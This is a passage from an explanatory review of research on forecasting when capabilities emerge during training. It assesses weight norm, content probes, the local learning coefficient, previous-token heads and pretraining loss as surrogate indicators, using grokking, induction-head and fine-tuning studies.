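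Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, first confirmed the pattern in networks whose norm was free to change. With a modulus of 59, networks generalised at a norm between 54.8 and 56.4, whether they trained on 30 percent of the pairs or 65 percent. With stronger weight decay, changing the learning rate tenfold changed the time to generalise sevenfold but changed the norm at which networks generalised by less than 1 percent. Based on these runs alone, it would have been reasonable to use a norm of about 55 as a warning threshold for generalisation.

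Once a network had memorised its training pairs, the researchers intervened by rescaling its weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The table gives the median number of steps the networks took to generalise, at the lowest learning rate the researchers tried and at a rate eight times higher.

| Norm held at | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
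| 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalised at all four norms, so 55 is not a threshold that they have to reach. The norm affects how long they take. Over most of this range,

time to generalise ∝ e^(7.5ρ),

where ρ is the held norm divided by 54.6, so a norm 10 percent higher roughly doubles the wait. A single rescaling had little effect, because the norm soon drifted back.

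These experiments are strong evidence that the norm is a cause of T, at least in this setting, but it is still a poor surrogate. An alarm set at 55 would never have gone off in the runs held at 62.8, yet all of them generalised. The norm also fails the Prentice criterion, because T still depended on the recipe when S was the same. At a norm of 54.6, the higher learning rate cut the wait from 4,077 steps to 1,256.

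The causal effect of the weight norm also has limits. Many networks include layer normalisation, which rescales activations and so makes the size of many weights irrelevant. In a transformer with layer normalisation, Truong and colleagues found that the total norm at generalisation varied widely, and that holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed changed the timing of generalisation by at most a factor of two. In the secret-positions task, the norm at generalisation depended on the amount of training data. They also cite other researchers who observed grokking while the norm was rising.

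*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026) tests the Prentice criterion even more directly. Howe sorted the training pairs for addition modulo 97 into groups and added a second training objective that rewarded the network for representing pairs in the same group similarly. In some runs the groups were pairs with the same sum, in others pairs with the same difference, and in others random sets. This changed what the network had to represent without changing the data.

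| Training | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 |
| Groups with the same sum | 22 of 30 |
| Groups with the same difference | 14 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |
| Ordinary, with the norm copied from same-sum runs | 0 of 15 |

The second objective raised the norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150. For the last row, Howe took a same-sum run, recorded its norm at every epoch, and forced an ordinary run with the same seed to follow that record exactly. The norm histories matched, but 22 of 30 runs generalised under one recipe and none of 15 did under the other. The norm therefore fails the criterion. Some of the 15 might have generalised eventually, since Truong and colleagues found that a high norm delays grokking rather than preventing it, but a difference in timing also violates the criterion.

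The results fit an explanation based on what the network represents. Computing a difference requires the same sines and cosines as computing a sum, so that objective did not interfere, whereas a network can satisfy the random grouping only by memorising it. Howe therefore also tracked two indicators of content: how tightly unseen pairs with the same sum cluster together inside the network, and how far its representation of numbers concentrates in a few frequencies. In all 51 runs that generalised, at least one of the two had crossed a modest threshold beforehand. But crossing the threshold did not guarantee generalisation. In one stalled run that Howe describes, the frequency score had reached 0.54, above the threshold of 0.45, but test accuracy was only 28 percent at the end of training.

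### Forecasts across 466 runs

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* covers 466 grokking runs on either modular arithmetic or handwritten digit recognition. Interventions such as added objectives and fixed norms change the time of generalisation by up to about a hundredfold. Some runs never generalise, so Howe could also count false alarms. Each forecasting rule can raise only one alarm per run. Howe set the thresholds on one part of the data so that at most 5 percent of non-generalising runs triggered an alarm, then measured the lead time on the remaining data.

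On familiar recipes, a rule that combined several indicators worked well, giving a median warning of 10,400 steps on new seeds, or 60 percent of the delay before generalisation. Howe then registered predictions in advance and trained fresh networks, including some with the norm held at a value absent from the earlier data. The median warning was 18,000 steps. Most work on progress measures does not include real forecasting of this kind.

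The harder test was to fit the rules on unmodified runs only and apply them to runs with an intervention. The weight norm then gave no warning, because the interventions held it at values at which unmodified networks never generalise, and a rule fitted to those networks raised no alarm at such values. The combined rule also failed, because it relied on the norm and similar features to keep false alarms low. A content probe, which measures task-relevant structure in the network's representations, still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning.

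In Prentice's terms, the interventions changed the relation between the norm and T but left much of the relation between content and T intact. This is plausible because a network can hardly classify new digits correctly without representing what distinguishes them, however it was trained. Content is therefore closer to the best case in Fleming and DeMets's diagrams, where every effect on the outcome passes through the surrogate, while the norm is more like cholesterol, which is one of several influences on the outcome.

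The 5 percent limit on false alarms also favoured features that separated generalising from non-generalising runs under the old recipe, the same features that failed under a new one. A developer who worries more about misses might do better with the content probe alone and a looser limit. To solve this, Howe combined the content probe with a range of norms in which generalisation is possible, taken from earlier experiments instead of fitted to the data. This gave 12,400 steps of warning under the changed recipes, with no misses, but it requires knowing how the capability arises.

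Even content was unreliable in the arithmetic runs, where no rule could meet the 5 percent limit because some networks that never generalised showed stronger signs of progress than successful ones did before they generalised. Fitted thresholds did not transfer between arithmetic and digits in either direction. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain when few runs fail to generalise. Howe required at least five such runs in each part of the data, but five runs without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate as high as 45 percent.

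The most instructive failure was a probe that needed no labels, only the spectrum of the network's internal activity. A probe that works without labels would be very useful for detecting a capability that nobody has thought to test. In validation it gave 34,200 steps of warning, far more than any other indicator. Howe then ran a confirmation with the criteria for failure fixed in advance. The probe raised false alarms on new runs that could not generalise, and inspecting individual runs showed that it was largely detecting the intervention.

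Such a probe can look good when runs from different training recipes are pooled. Suppose half the runs include an intervention that brings generalisation forward from 40,000 steps to 10,000. A probe that reads 1 in those runs and 0 in the others would correlate almost perfectly with early generalisation. But it would have the same value in every run of a given recipe, so it couldn't predict which of those runs would generalise earlier. If a third recipe changed the network in a similar way but prevented generalisation, the probe would give a false alarm in every run. The pooled correlation can't distinguish this probe from a good one, so researchers have to look within recipes and at interventions that change the network without producing the capability.

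Local dimension, another label-free indicator, has not yet been tested as stringently. It is roughly the number of independent directions in which a network's activations vary around a given input. *Less is More* (2025) tracked it in networks trained on addition modulo 197 with seven different amounts of data. In the five runs that generalised, the dimension rose and then dropped. In the two with the least data, which did not generalise, it rose and then stayed mostly flat. The drop therefore matched generalisation in all seven runs, but the amount of data differed between them and could have affected the dimension directly.

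### The local learning coefficient

Language models usually train on far more data than these networks and repeat it much less. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, caution that nobody has shown that the numerical results on grokking carry over to them. Researchers have, however, measured one general-purpose indicator in small language models. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how much freedom there is to change a model's weights without making its loss worse. (It has nothing to do with the death rate λ in the Prentice criterion.)

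Start from weights at which the loss is at a local minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, so does this volume, and λ describes how fast:

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

where c is a constant (the full formula also has a logarithmic factor). Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y. If its loss is x² + y², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is x² + y⁴, the region is longer in the y direction, its area is proportional to ε^(1/2) × ε^(1/4), and λ is 0.75. If the loss is x² and y makes no difference, λ is 0.5. A lower λ means more freedom, and in this sense a simpler model. Ordinary curvature, or sharpness, which researchers have long used to predict generalisation, cannot tell the last two cases apart.

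Nobody can compute this volume directly for millions of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore proposed an estimate. From a checkpoint, a program takes many small random steps that favour low loss and stay near the starting point. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the way − loss at the checkpoint),

where n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the steps favour low loss. If many nearby settings are almost as good as the checkpoint, the average loss rises little and the estimate is low. Strictly, λ is defined only at a local minimum, and most checkpoints are not at one, but the estimates have been stable in practice when the steps stay close enough.

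The reason to expect λ to change along with capabilities comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics. For large n, a Bayesian learner favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss there. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 higher than another, but a λ that is lower by 10. The simpler solution wins until n reaches about 9,100 examples, and then the more accurate one takes over. The loss falls and λ rises, both quite suddenly. Ordinary training is not Bayesian, however, and how closely it follows the same pattern is an open question.

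In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the estimate in two small transformers, one of which was a language model with about 3 million weights. They divided the language model's training into five stages at the points where the curve of λ levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Steps | What changed in the language model |
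|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learned which word pieces tend to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common longer phrases and began to use word position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Parts that look back at the previous token formed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Parts that continue repeated sequences formed |
| After 17,000 | They found no significant change |

The second transformer learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Late in training it kept improving on typical inputs but became worse on unusually large ones, and λ fell at the same time. This is close to what a developer would want from an indicator, because λ changed as the model developed a weakness that its performance on typical inputs did not show. But λ also fell in the language model's third stage, when a useful mechanism was forming. A developer therefore can't tell from a fall in λ whether the model is gaining an ability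 or losing one.

Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages with other seeds, but they did not establish that the changes in λ cause the changes in the model, or the reverse. They also searched for changes after fixing the boundaries. With enough measurements, at least one will probably change during almost any long stretch of training, so the matches are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. The researchers expect only large changes to show up in λ, so it could miss a dangerous capability that involves a small part of the model.

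Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, did start with a prediction. They extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the reward the model gets and the best it could get. The theory implied that training should move in sudden steps from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. They tested this on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in a grid, where the cheese was most often in the top-left corner. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random, then to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret dropped and λ rose sharply.

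The prediction covered the direction of the change but not its timing, and the drops in regret were visible without λ. In every run that reached the final stage, λ then declined gradually while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. A monitor that treated any sustained movement of λ as a change in capability would have raised a false alarm in each of these runs.

No one has yet run tests like Howe's on λ, measuring its false-alarm rate and intervening to separate the indicator from the capability. Barez and colleagues call the evidence for λ "largely retrospective" and say that nobody has yet used it to predict a transition in advance. Hoogland and colleagues' method would be hard to use for such predictions because it locates each boundary on a smoothed curve of the whole run, and a plateau is hard to recognise until the curve starts to move again.

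## Forecasting induction heads from the circuit that precedes them

In the second half of *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe turned from grokking to small language models and forecast a single capability, copying, from an indicator specific to it. Copying means continuing a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Researchers understand the mechanism behind copying unusually well, and they know that one part of it usually forms before the rest.

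### How a language model copies

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. At every position in the text, a head gives a weight to that position and each earlier one, and brings in information mainly from those with the largest weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated text. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely as the next token, because "sat" came after "cat" the first time. It does this for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

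An induction head can't continue a repeated sequence by itself. At the second "cat", it has to find "sat", the token that followed the first "cat", but the model's initial representation of "sat" contains nothing about "cat". In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the token just before it and adds that token's identity to the representation, so the representation of "sat" now includes "cat" as the preceding token. The induction head can then attend to "sat" and copy it to the output. A one-layer model has no earlier layer to do the first step, and Olsson and colleagues found that ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads.

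*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much induction heads depend on previous-token heads. When the model read random sequences twice, one induction head put 70 percent of its attention on the correct token. Removing the model's two previous-token heads reduced this to 1 percent.

Copying ability appears suddenly. Olsson and colleagues' larger models acquired most of it between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, in the first 1 or 2 percent of training. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better during this period at completing the repeated name "Dursleys", but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

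Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, explain the jump with a simple model in which the strength of the mechanism is a product of three parts, a × b × c. If each part is at 0.1, the product is 0.001, and doubling one part raises it only to 0.002. Training therefore improves each part slowly while the others are weak. As all three grow, improving any one of them has a larger effect, and the product rises sharply. In small transformers, they identified the parts as passing on the previous token, matching it, and copying the result. When they supplied two of the parts ready-made, the model learned the remaining one fairly smoothly.

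The jump doesn't seem to need any special data either. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training examples that most influenced induction heads were spread evenly over training. The heads continued to develop even with 95 percent of the examples masked during the jump. If the mechanism builds up gradually like this, measuring one of its parts could give warning of the jump.

### Thirty seeds of one recipe

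Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with plenty of repetition, changing only the seed. Howe counted copying as having emerged once repetition lowered the loss on random sequences by at least 2 nats, which makes the right token roughly seven times as probable. The alarm was triggered when a first-layer head reached a previous-token score of 0.10, where 1 means the head attends only to the preceding token.

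Copying emerged in all 30 runs, between 5,650 and 7,400 steps. It emerged earlier in runs where the previous-token head formed earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (95 percent interval, 0.911 to 0.995). The head formed a median of 975 steps before copying emerged, about 15 percent of the training up to that point.

| Signal in the 30 runs | Rank correlation with emergence time | Median lead time |
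|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score reaches 0.10 | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss falls to 2.077 | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| First slight signs of copying | −0.03 | – |

The loss rule ranked the runs just as well, helped by a threshold that Howe chose with hindsight. But it gave almost no warning, because the loss reached the threshold only once the jump was under way, and in at least one run 25 steps too late. A high rank correlation doesn't require forecasting, since the emergence time itself would score a perfect 1 with a lead of zero. Howe had planned to compare the rules by rank correlation alone, and by that standard the previous-token head had no advantage. After this result, Howe always reported ranking and lead time together.

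The differences between seeds were modest. Always guessing 6,525 steps, the middle of the range, would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps. Using the indicator reduced the largest error to about 150 steps, so it adds information about individual runs, although the training recipe alone already allowed a decent guess.

### Intervals and blind tests

Howe used split-conformal calibration to give each forecast a margin of error. This method doesn't assume the errors follow a particular distribution. It applies the forecast, here "alarm plus 975 steps", to runs with known outcomes and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a 90 percent interval from n runs, the margin is the error at rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 15 runs, that is the largest error. If a new run uses the same recipe, its error is equally likely to take any of the 16 places in the ranking, so the chance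 that it exceeds the other 15 is 1 in 16.

Howe's intervals were about 300 steps wide and contained the emergence time in all 15 remaining runs. The same method gave valid intervals for the loss rule, but only about 50 steps in advance.

The argument about 16 equally likely places fails if the recipe changes. Howe therefore froze the alarm threshold and the interval, registered them publicly and tested them on two new recipes. The first used a wider network and less repetition, and the interval was right in 10 of 10 runs, with a rank correlation of 0.988. The second used a new artificial language, and the interval was right in 9 of 10 runs, with a rank correlation of 0.952.

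### Runs that cannot learn to copy

These results provide no evidence about false alarms, because every ordinary run learned to copy. To measure false alarms, Howe built "manufactured negatives", which are runs where the capability could not form. Ten used the same language without repetition, so the models had nothing to learn copying from. Five used one-layer models. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15, or in six blocked runs that accompanied the blind tests.

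Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition. It didn't, because in this language the next token depends only on the current one. Looking one token further back helps only when sequences repeat, so repetition caused both the head and the capability.

Howe then designed a "trap" language to separate them, in which the next token also depends on the token before the current one. A previous-token head therefore lowers the loss straight away, whether or not anything repeats. Howe removed the repetition again and trained ten models. The alarm went off in all ten, between 650 and 4,400 steps, though none could learn to copy.

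In the trap language, S rises through a process that does not lead to T. The head forms because it helps with ordinary prediction, and no induction head ever uses it. The Prentice criterion also fails, because the alarm predicts copying only in runs with repetition. Ordinary text probably resembles the trap language more than the simple one, because the next word nearly always depends on more than the current word. The perfect record on the first set of blocked runs was therefore partly due to an unusually convenient language.

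Howe fixed this by raising the alarm only when the previous-token score and the first slight signs of copying both crossed their thresholds at the same evaluation. This rule raised no false alarms in the ten trap runs or the ten earlier runs without repetition. In ten trap-language runs that did learn to copy, it ranked the emergence times perfectly and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Both signals were necessary, because the copying signal also gave brief false alarms on its own in two of ten runs.

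In total, the appropriate version of the rule raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 9 percent. The perfect ranking also warrants some caution, because the previous-token head forms early anyway in the trap language, so the combined alarm probably goes off when the behavioural signal does. In the simple language, that signal had no relation to the timing of emergence.

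The repair is also of limited use for detecting hidden capabilities. It requires the model to already show a weak form of the behaviour the indicator was supposed to predict, and the developer to know which behaviour to test.

### From a fixed gap to a proportion

The two blind tests had changed the network and the data but hardly affected how quickly the models learned to copy. Howe next varied the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and the batch size. Halving the learning rate multiplied the gap between alarm and emergence by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. At about 2,200 steps, the gap was twice what the fixed interval allowed, so the frozen rule would have failed.

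Across 80 runs from all the recipes so far, the alarm came at a median of 84.3 percent of the time to emergence. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a proportion,

emergence time ≈ 1.19 × alarm time,

with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. Because Howe had found this pattern after the fact, it needed a blind test of its own. All five runs at a new learning rate fell inside the interval, with ratios between 1.16 and 1.23.

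The new proportional rule gives a much wider interval. For an alarm at step 5,500, the fixed rule predicts emergence between steps 6,325 and 6,625, and the proportional rule predicts it between about 6,100 and 7,480. The wider interval spans nearly 1,400 steps, while the emergence times for all 30 seeds of the original recipe fell within 1,750 steps of each other. Allowing for a change of recipe therefore removes most of the forecast's precision about individual runs.

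Howe considers it an open question why the alarm comes about 84 percent of the way to emergence. The threshold must be part of the answer, since a lower one would set off the alarm earlier. The proportion also varied from 74 to 90 percent, which left a remaining wait of 10 to 26 percent of the total. A recipe that slows everything down delays most training milestones together, so a roughly constant ratio between two of them is weak evidence that one depends on the other.

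### Pythia and OLMo

Howe also looked for the same sequence in models that other people had trained on ordinary text. In five Pythia runs, the previous-token score reached about 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens, while copying was still close to zero. At the next checkpoint, after 2.1 billion tokens, copying was at full strength. Both generations of OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, had a checkpoint with the previous-token head but not copying. In the newer generation, the head was present after 1 billion tokens, and copying had appeared by the next checkpoint Howe examined, at 21 billion.

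This supports the order of events in real language models but gives little evidence about their timing. Howe notes that all five Pythia runs jumped at the same checkpoint and takes this as a sign that the training recipe determines when copying appears. But Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so runs that jumped several hundred steps apart within that gap would look identical.

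Howe also writes that public collections have only one run per recipe. *PolyPythias* is an exception, with ten seeds per size, but it has the same gap between checkpoints. The number-repetition task that Baherwani and colleagues studied would be a better test, because different seeds learned it at widely different times. Researchers could check whether the seeds that formed previous-token heads early were also the first to learn that task.

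### Predicting the onset from the recipe

A developer can also predict when copying will appear without looking inside the model at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted an equation to 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion weights:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

U is the number of training steps before induction heads begin to form, B is the number of sequences in a batch, and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by about 23 percent. Model size made no significant difference.

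For Pythia, which trains on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the equation predicts onset at about 400 steps. Howe measured the jump between steps 512 and 1,000, so the prediction is somewhat early but of the right order of magnitude. Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed onset, measured in tokens. That figure overstates the equation's accuracy, because the number of tokens is U × B × C, so B and C are factors in both the predicted and observed values. The equation still did very well when they predicted the number of steps for models left out of the fit, explaining between 77 and 93 percent of the variance.

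In the terms of a clinical trial, this equation predicts T directly from Z, without a surrogate. Howe objects that it gives every seed of a recipe the same forecast. But onset varied much less between seeds than between recipes when Aoyama and colleagues trained six recipes with three seeds each. The average onset ranged from about 800 steps to about 20,000 across recipes, while the standard deviation among seeds of one recipe was between 2 and 16 percent. An indicator that ranks seeds accurately therefore explains only the small part of the variation that the recipe doesn't explain.

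They also trained 60 small models on text with controlled amounts of repetition to find out what determines whether induction heads form at all. Formation depended on how often a token recurred and how often it was then followed by the same token as before. When 10 percent of tokens were recurrences, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30 percent of the time, but not at 10 or 20 percent. A developer could use a boundary like this to design manufactured negatives that still contain some repetition. These would be harder to distinguish from normal runs than Howe's negatives, which contained no repetition.

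### What happens when the recipe changes

Howe's 30 seeds are strong evidence of individual-level surrogacy, but using the previous-token head to judge a new recipe requires trial-level surrogacy. Several experiments are relevant to trial-level surrogacy, though most were designed to answer other questions.

| Change to training | Previous-token head | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate or smaller batch (Howe) | Later | Later |
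| No repetition, simple language (Howe) | Never forms | Never forms |
| No repetition, trap language (Howe) | Forms | Never forms |
| Earlier training on bracket sequences (Fittschen and colleagues) | Present from the start | No earlier than usual |
| Previous-token attention imposed on one head (Singh and colleagues) | Perfect from the start | Hardly any change |
| Heads given direct access to the previous token (Olsson and colleagues) | Not needed | Forms even in one-layer models |

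Fittschen and colleagues trained models on sequences of opening and closing brackets, then on English. The bracket training left the models with one previous-token head, but they formed induction heads no earlier than models without it. Howe's alarm would have gone off at the first step of English training, and the proportional rule would have predicted that copying would start almost immediately.

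Singh and colleagues changed S directly by forcing one first-layer head to attend perfectly to the previous token throughout training. The jump came at nearly the same time as it did without this change, because the model still had to learn the other parts of the circuit. Their transformers learned to label images from examples rather than predict text, but labeling images this way relies on the same kind of circuit.

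Supplying more of the mechanism does help. Fittschen and colleagues copied parts of a model trained on English into an untrained one. Copying the first layer alone gave the new model 14 percent of the advantage that copying the whole model would have given, and adding two previous-token heads raised this to 64 percent. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first Pythia checkpoint that could do a task and imposed them on the previous checkpoint, which brought out most of the ability. Previous-token heads are therefore a cause of copying, but making them appear sooner helps only if the rest of the mechanism is ready.

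The altered heads in Olsson and colleagues' experiment produce the opposite error. Each head could mix information about the previous token into what it searched, so even a one-layer model learned to use repeated text. The model reached T without S, as in Recipe C, so a developer watching for previous-token heads could miss the capability.

The order in which the parts of an induction circuit form can also vary. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) analyses a simplified two-layer transformer in which the second layer tends to learn its part before the first layer learns to attend to the previous token. In such a model, tracking previous-token attention would give a late warning of induction heads.

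The previous-token head is thus a good surrogate when a recipe change speeds up or slows down training, but an unreliable one when the data or architecture changes. A developer who had varied only learning rates and batch sizes would find an excellent relation between S and T across recipes, and could easily make the mistake of trusting it for data and architecture changes too.

### Capabilities without a known precursor

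Howe acknowledges that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Howe knew the order in which induction heads form before training any models, because other researchers had analyzed trained models and worked out how they copy. Researchers can't do this for a capability that no model has yet shown, but they may be able to for one that has already appeared in a smaller or older model, if the new model acquires it in the same way.

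General-purpose indicators would avoid this problem, but their record is weaker. In *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, Billa (2026) tracked several such indicators while training transformers of five sizes on eight simple tasks, such as sorting and multiplication. The best indicator was the effective number of dimensions in the model's activations. On the harder tasks, it changed before performance did in at least 75 percent of cases. The local learning coefficient changed at the same time as performance and gave no advance warning in any of 24 cases.

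Even the best of these indicators was poor at predicting which capability would come next. It put 78 percent of pairs of hard tasks in the right order, but mostly because some tasks are harder than others at every model size. When two tasks emerged in a different order in larger models than in smaller ones, it was right only 26 percent of the time. In three Pythia models, the warning signals for individual skills were inconsistent. Billa attributes this to the small transformers having trained directly on the tasks the indicator measured, whereas Pythia learned from a mixture of ordinary text.

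## Pretraining loss as a stand-in for downstream capability

Every developer already logs pretraining loss, a general-purpose indicator. In Howe's copying experiments, it ranked the seeds almost perfectly but gave hardly any warning. But developers mostly use loss to choose between recipes, assuming that the one with the lower loss will produce the more capable model. That assumption is a claim of trial-level surrogacy, and several large studies bear on it.

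### One curve for models of different sizes

Loss costs almost nothing to measure, because training computes it anyway. It also improves smoothly enough to extrapolate. For a model with p weights trained on d tokens, researchers usually fit

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ,

where ε is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and the other Greek letters are constants. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted this formula to models with 4 to 34 million weights and used it to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. It worked only after a thorough search for good optimiser settings. With 4 combinations of settings per model size there was no pattern to extrapolate, and with 256 the predictions were accurate. Much larger extrapolations are less safe, because small errors in the data lead to very different estimates of ε.

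Predicting loss is useful only if loss predicts what a model can do. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. They tested checkpoints on 12 datasets and plotted each score against the loss. The rank correlations ranged from −0.80 to −0.996, but these alone would mean little because loss and test scores both trend during any run. More importantly, the points from all three models fell on the same curve, so model size added nothing to the prediction once the loss was known. Results from another 28 models, which had 300 million to 6 billion weights and very different amounts of training text, mostly fell on common curves too. This is what the Prentice criterion requires when model size and the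 amount of text are the interventions.

On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and a set of maths word problems in each language. On these, all three models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it, whatever their size.

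A threshold like this would make a simple alarm, but only for an ability that some earlier model has already acquired, because the curve at losses above 2.2 doesn't show which abilities will appear below it. The 2.2 figure also applies only to one mixture of text and one tokenizer.

### Is sudden emergence an artefact of the metric?

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that abilities seem to emerge suddenly because researchers score them with metrics that change abruptly. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1 percent to 3 percent to 35 percent. The model improves steadily, but its score stays nearly flat for a long time and then rises sharply.

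Du and colleagues tested this explanation by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. One was the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The other was the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). The Brier score improved before the threshold, but it got no better than 0.75 until the loss fell below 2.2. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 also scores 0.75 (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²), so the early improvement came from the models becoming less confident in their guesses.

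So the choice of metric can't explain every jump. But Du and colleagues did not rescore the maths problems, where Schaeffer's explanation is most plausible because a model has to get many tokens right in a row.

For a developer watching for a dangerous capability, the dispute is mainly about whether there is a measure that improves smoothly and can stand in for it. An exploit works only if the whole answer is correct, so the score that jumps may well be the proper measure of that capability. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a capability, the probability the model assigns to each correct token would rise well before the score and could give a warning. But the developer would have to know which answers to check.

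### Equal loss, different abilities

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) used artificial languages to look for models that had the same loss but differed in capability. Because they had written the rules that generated the text, they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, which was 3.196 in one language. They trained models to fill in missing words until the loss was close to this minimum, then tested whether a linear classifier could identify grammatical categories from the models' internal representations.

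They found three ways to change the test results while the loss stayed nearly constant. The first was to continue training after the loss had levelled off, which kept raising scores. The second was to use a larger model, which scored between 2 and 7 percentage points higher than a smaller one with the same loss. The third was to add an adversarial training objective, meant to lower test scores without raising the loss. The table compares the third method with ordinary training for a model with 235 million weights.

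| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table is a hypothetical model that represents each sentence by the correct probabilities for the missing word, and it has the best possible loss but the worst scores. Among the real models, those in flatter regions of the loss (where small changes to the weights raise the loss less) tended to score higher. On a third task, the adversarial model scored 5.5 points lower than the ordinary one, and the curvature of its loss was more than twice as large. Measuring curvature could therefore distinguish models that the loss could not.

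Du and colleagues reply that large language models are far from their minimum loss, so these results may not apply to them. They also point out that Liu and colleagues did further training on top of each model, while Du and colleagues only prompted theirs. Both points are fair, but the adversarial experiment is still a clear example of an intervention that, like recipe C, changes T in a way the loss does not measure.

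### Lower loss but worse fine-tuning

The difference between prompting a model and fine-tuning it matters a lot for hidden capabilities, because fine-tuning is one of the main ways to bring them out.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion weights. The base model improved on every test throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, however, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did 3 percent worse than the one from 2.3 trillion on a test of instruction following, and 2 percent worse on science questions. Its overall performance was similar to that of a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers did not see this decline in a model with 7 billion weights, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

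All the OLMo-1B checkpoints come from one run, so they aren't independent samples. The learning rate also fell during that run, which could explain some of the difference. Springer and colleagues therefore trained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, from scratch on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and eventually the extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. When they chose the best learning rate for each model, the decline disappeared on some tasks, but performance on the fine-tuning task itself still eventually fell with longer pretraining in two of six cases.

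They also proved a version of this for a simple linear network, which learns strong patterns in its data first and weak ones later. Each new pattern lowers the loss but also increases the damage that noise can do. Once the new patterns are weak enough, that added damage is larger than the reduction in loss.

Models trained on data other than language can also get worse at downstream tasks as their pretraining loss falls. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) trains models on electrical recordings of the brain. Twenty more passes through the data lowered one model's loss from 6.214 to 6.079, while its accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 59.1 to 57.1 percent.

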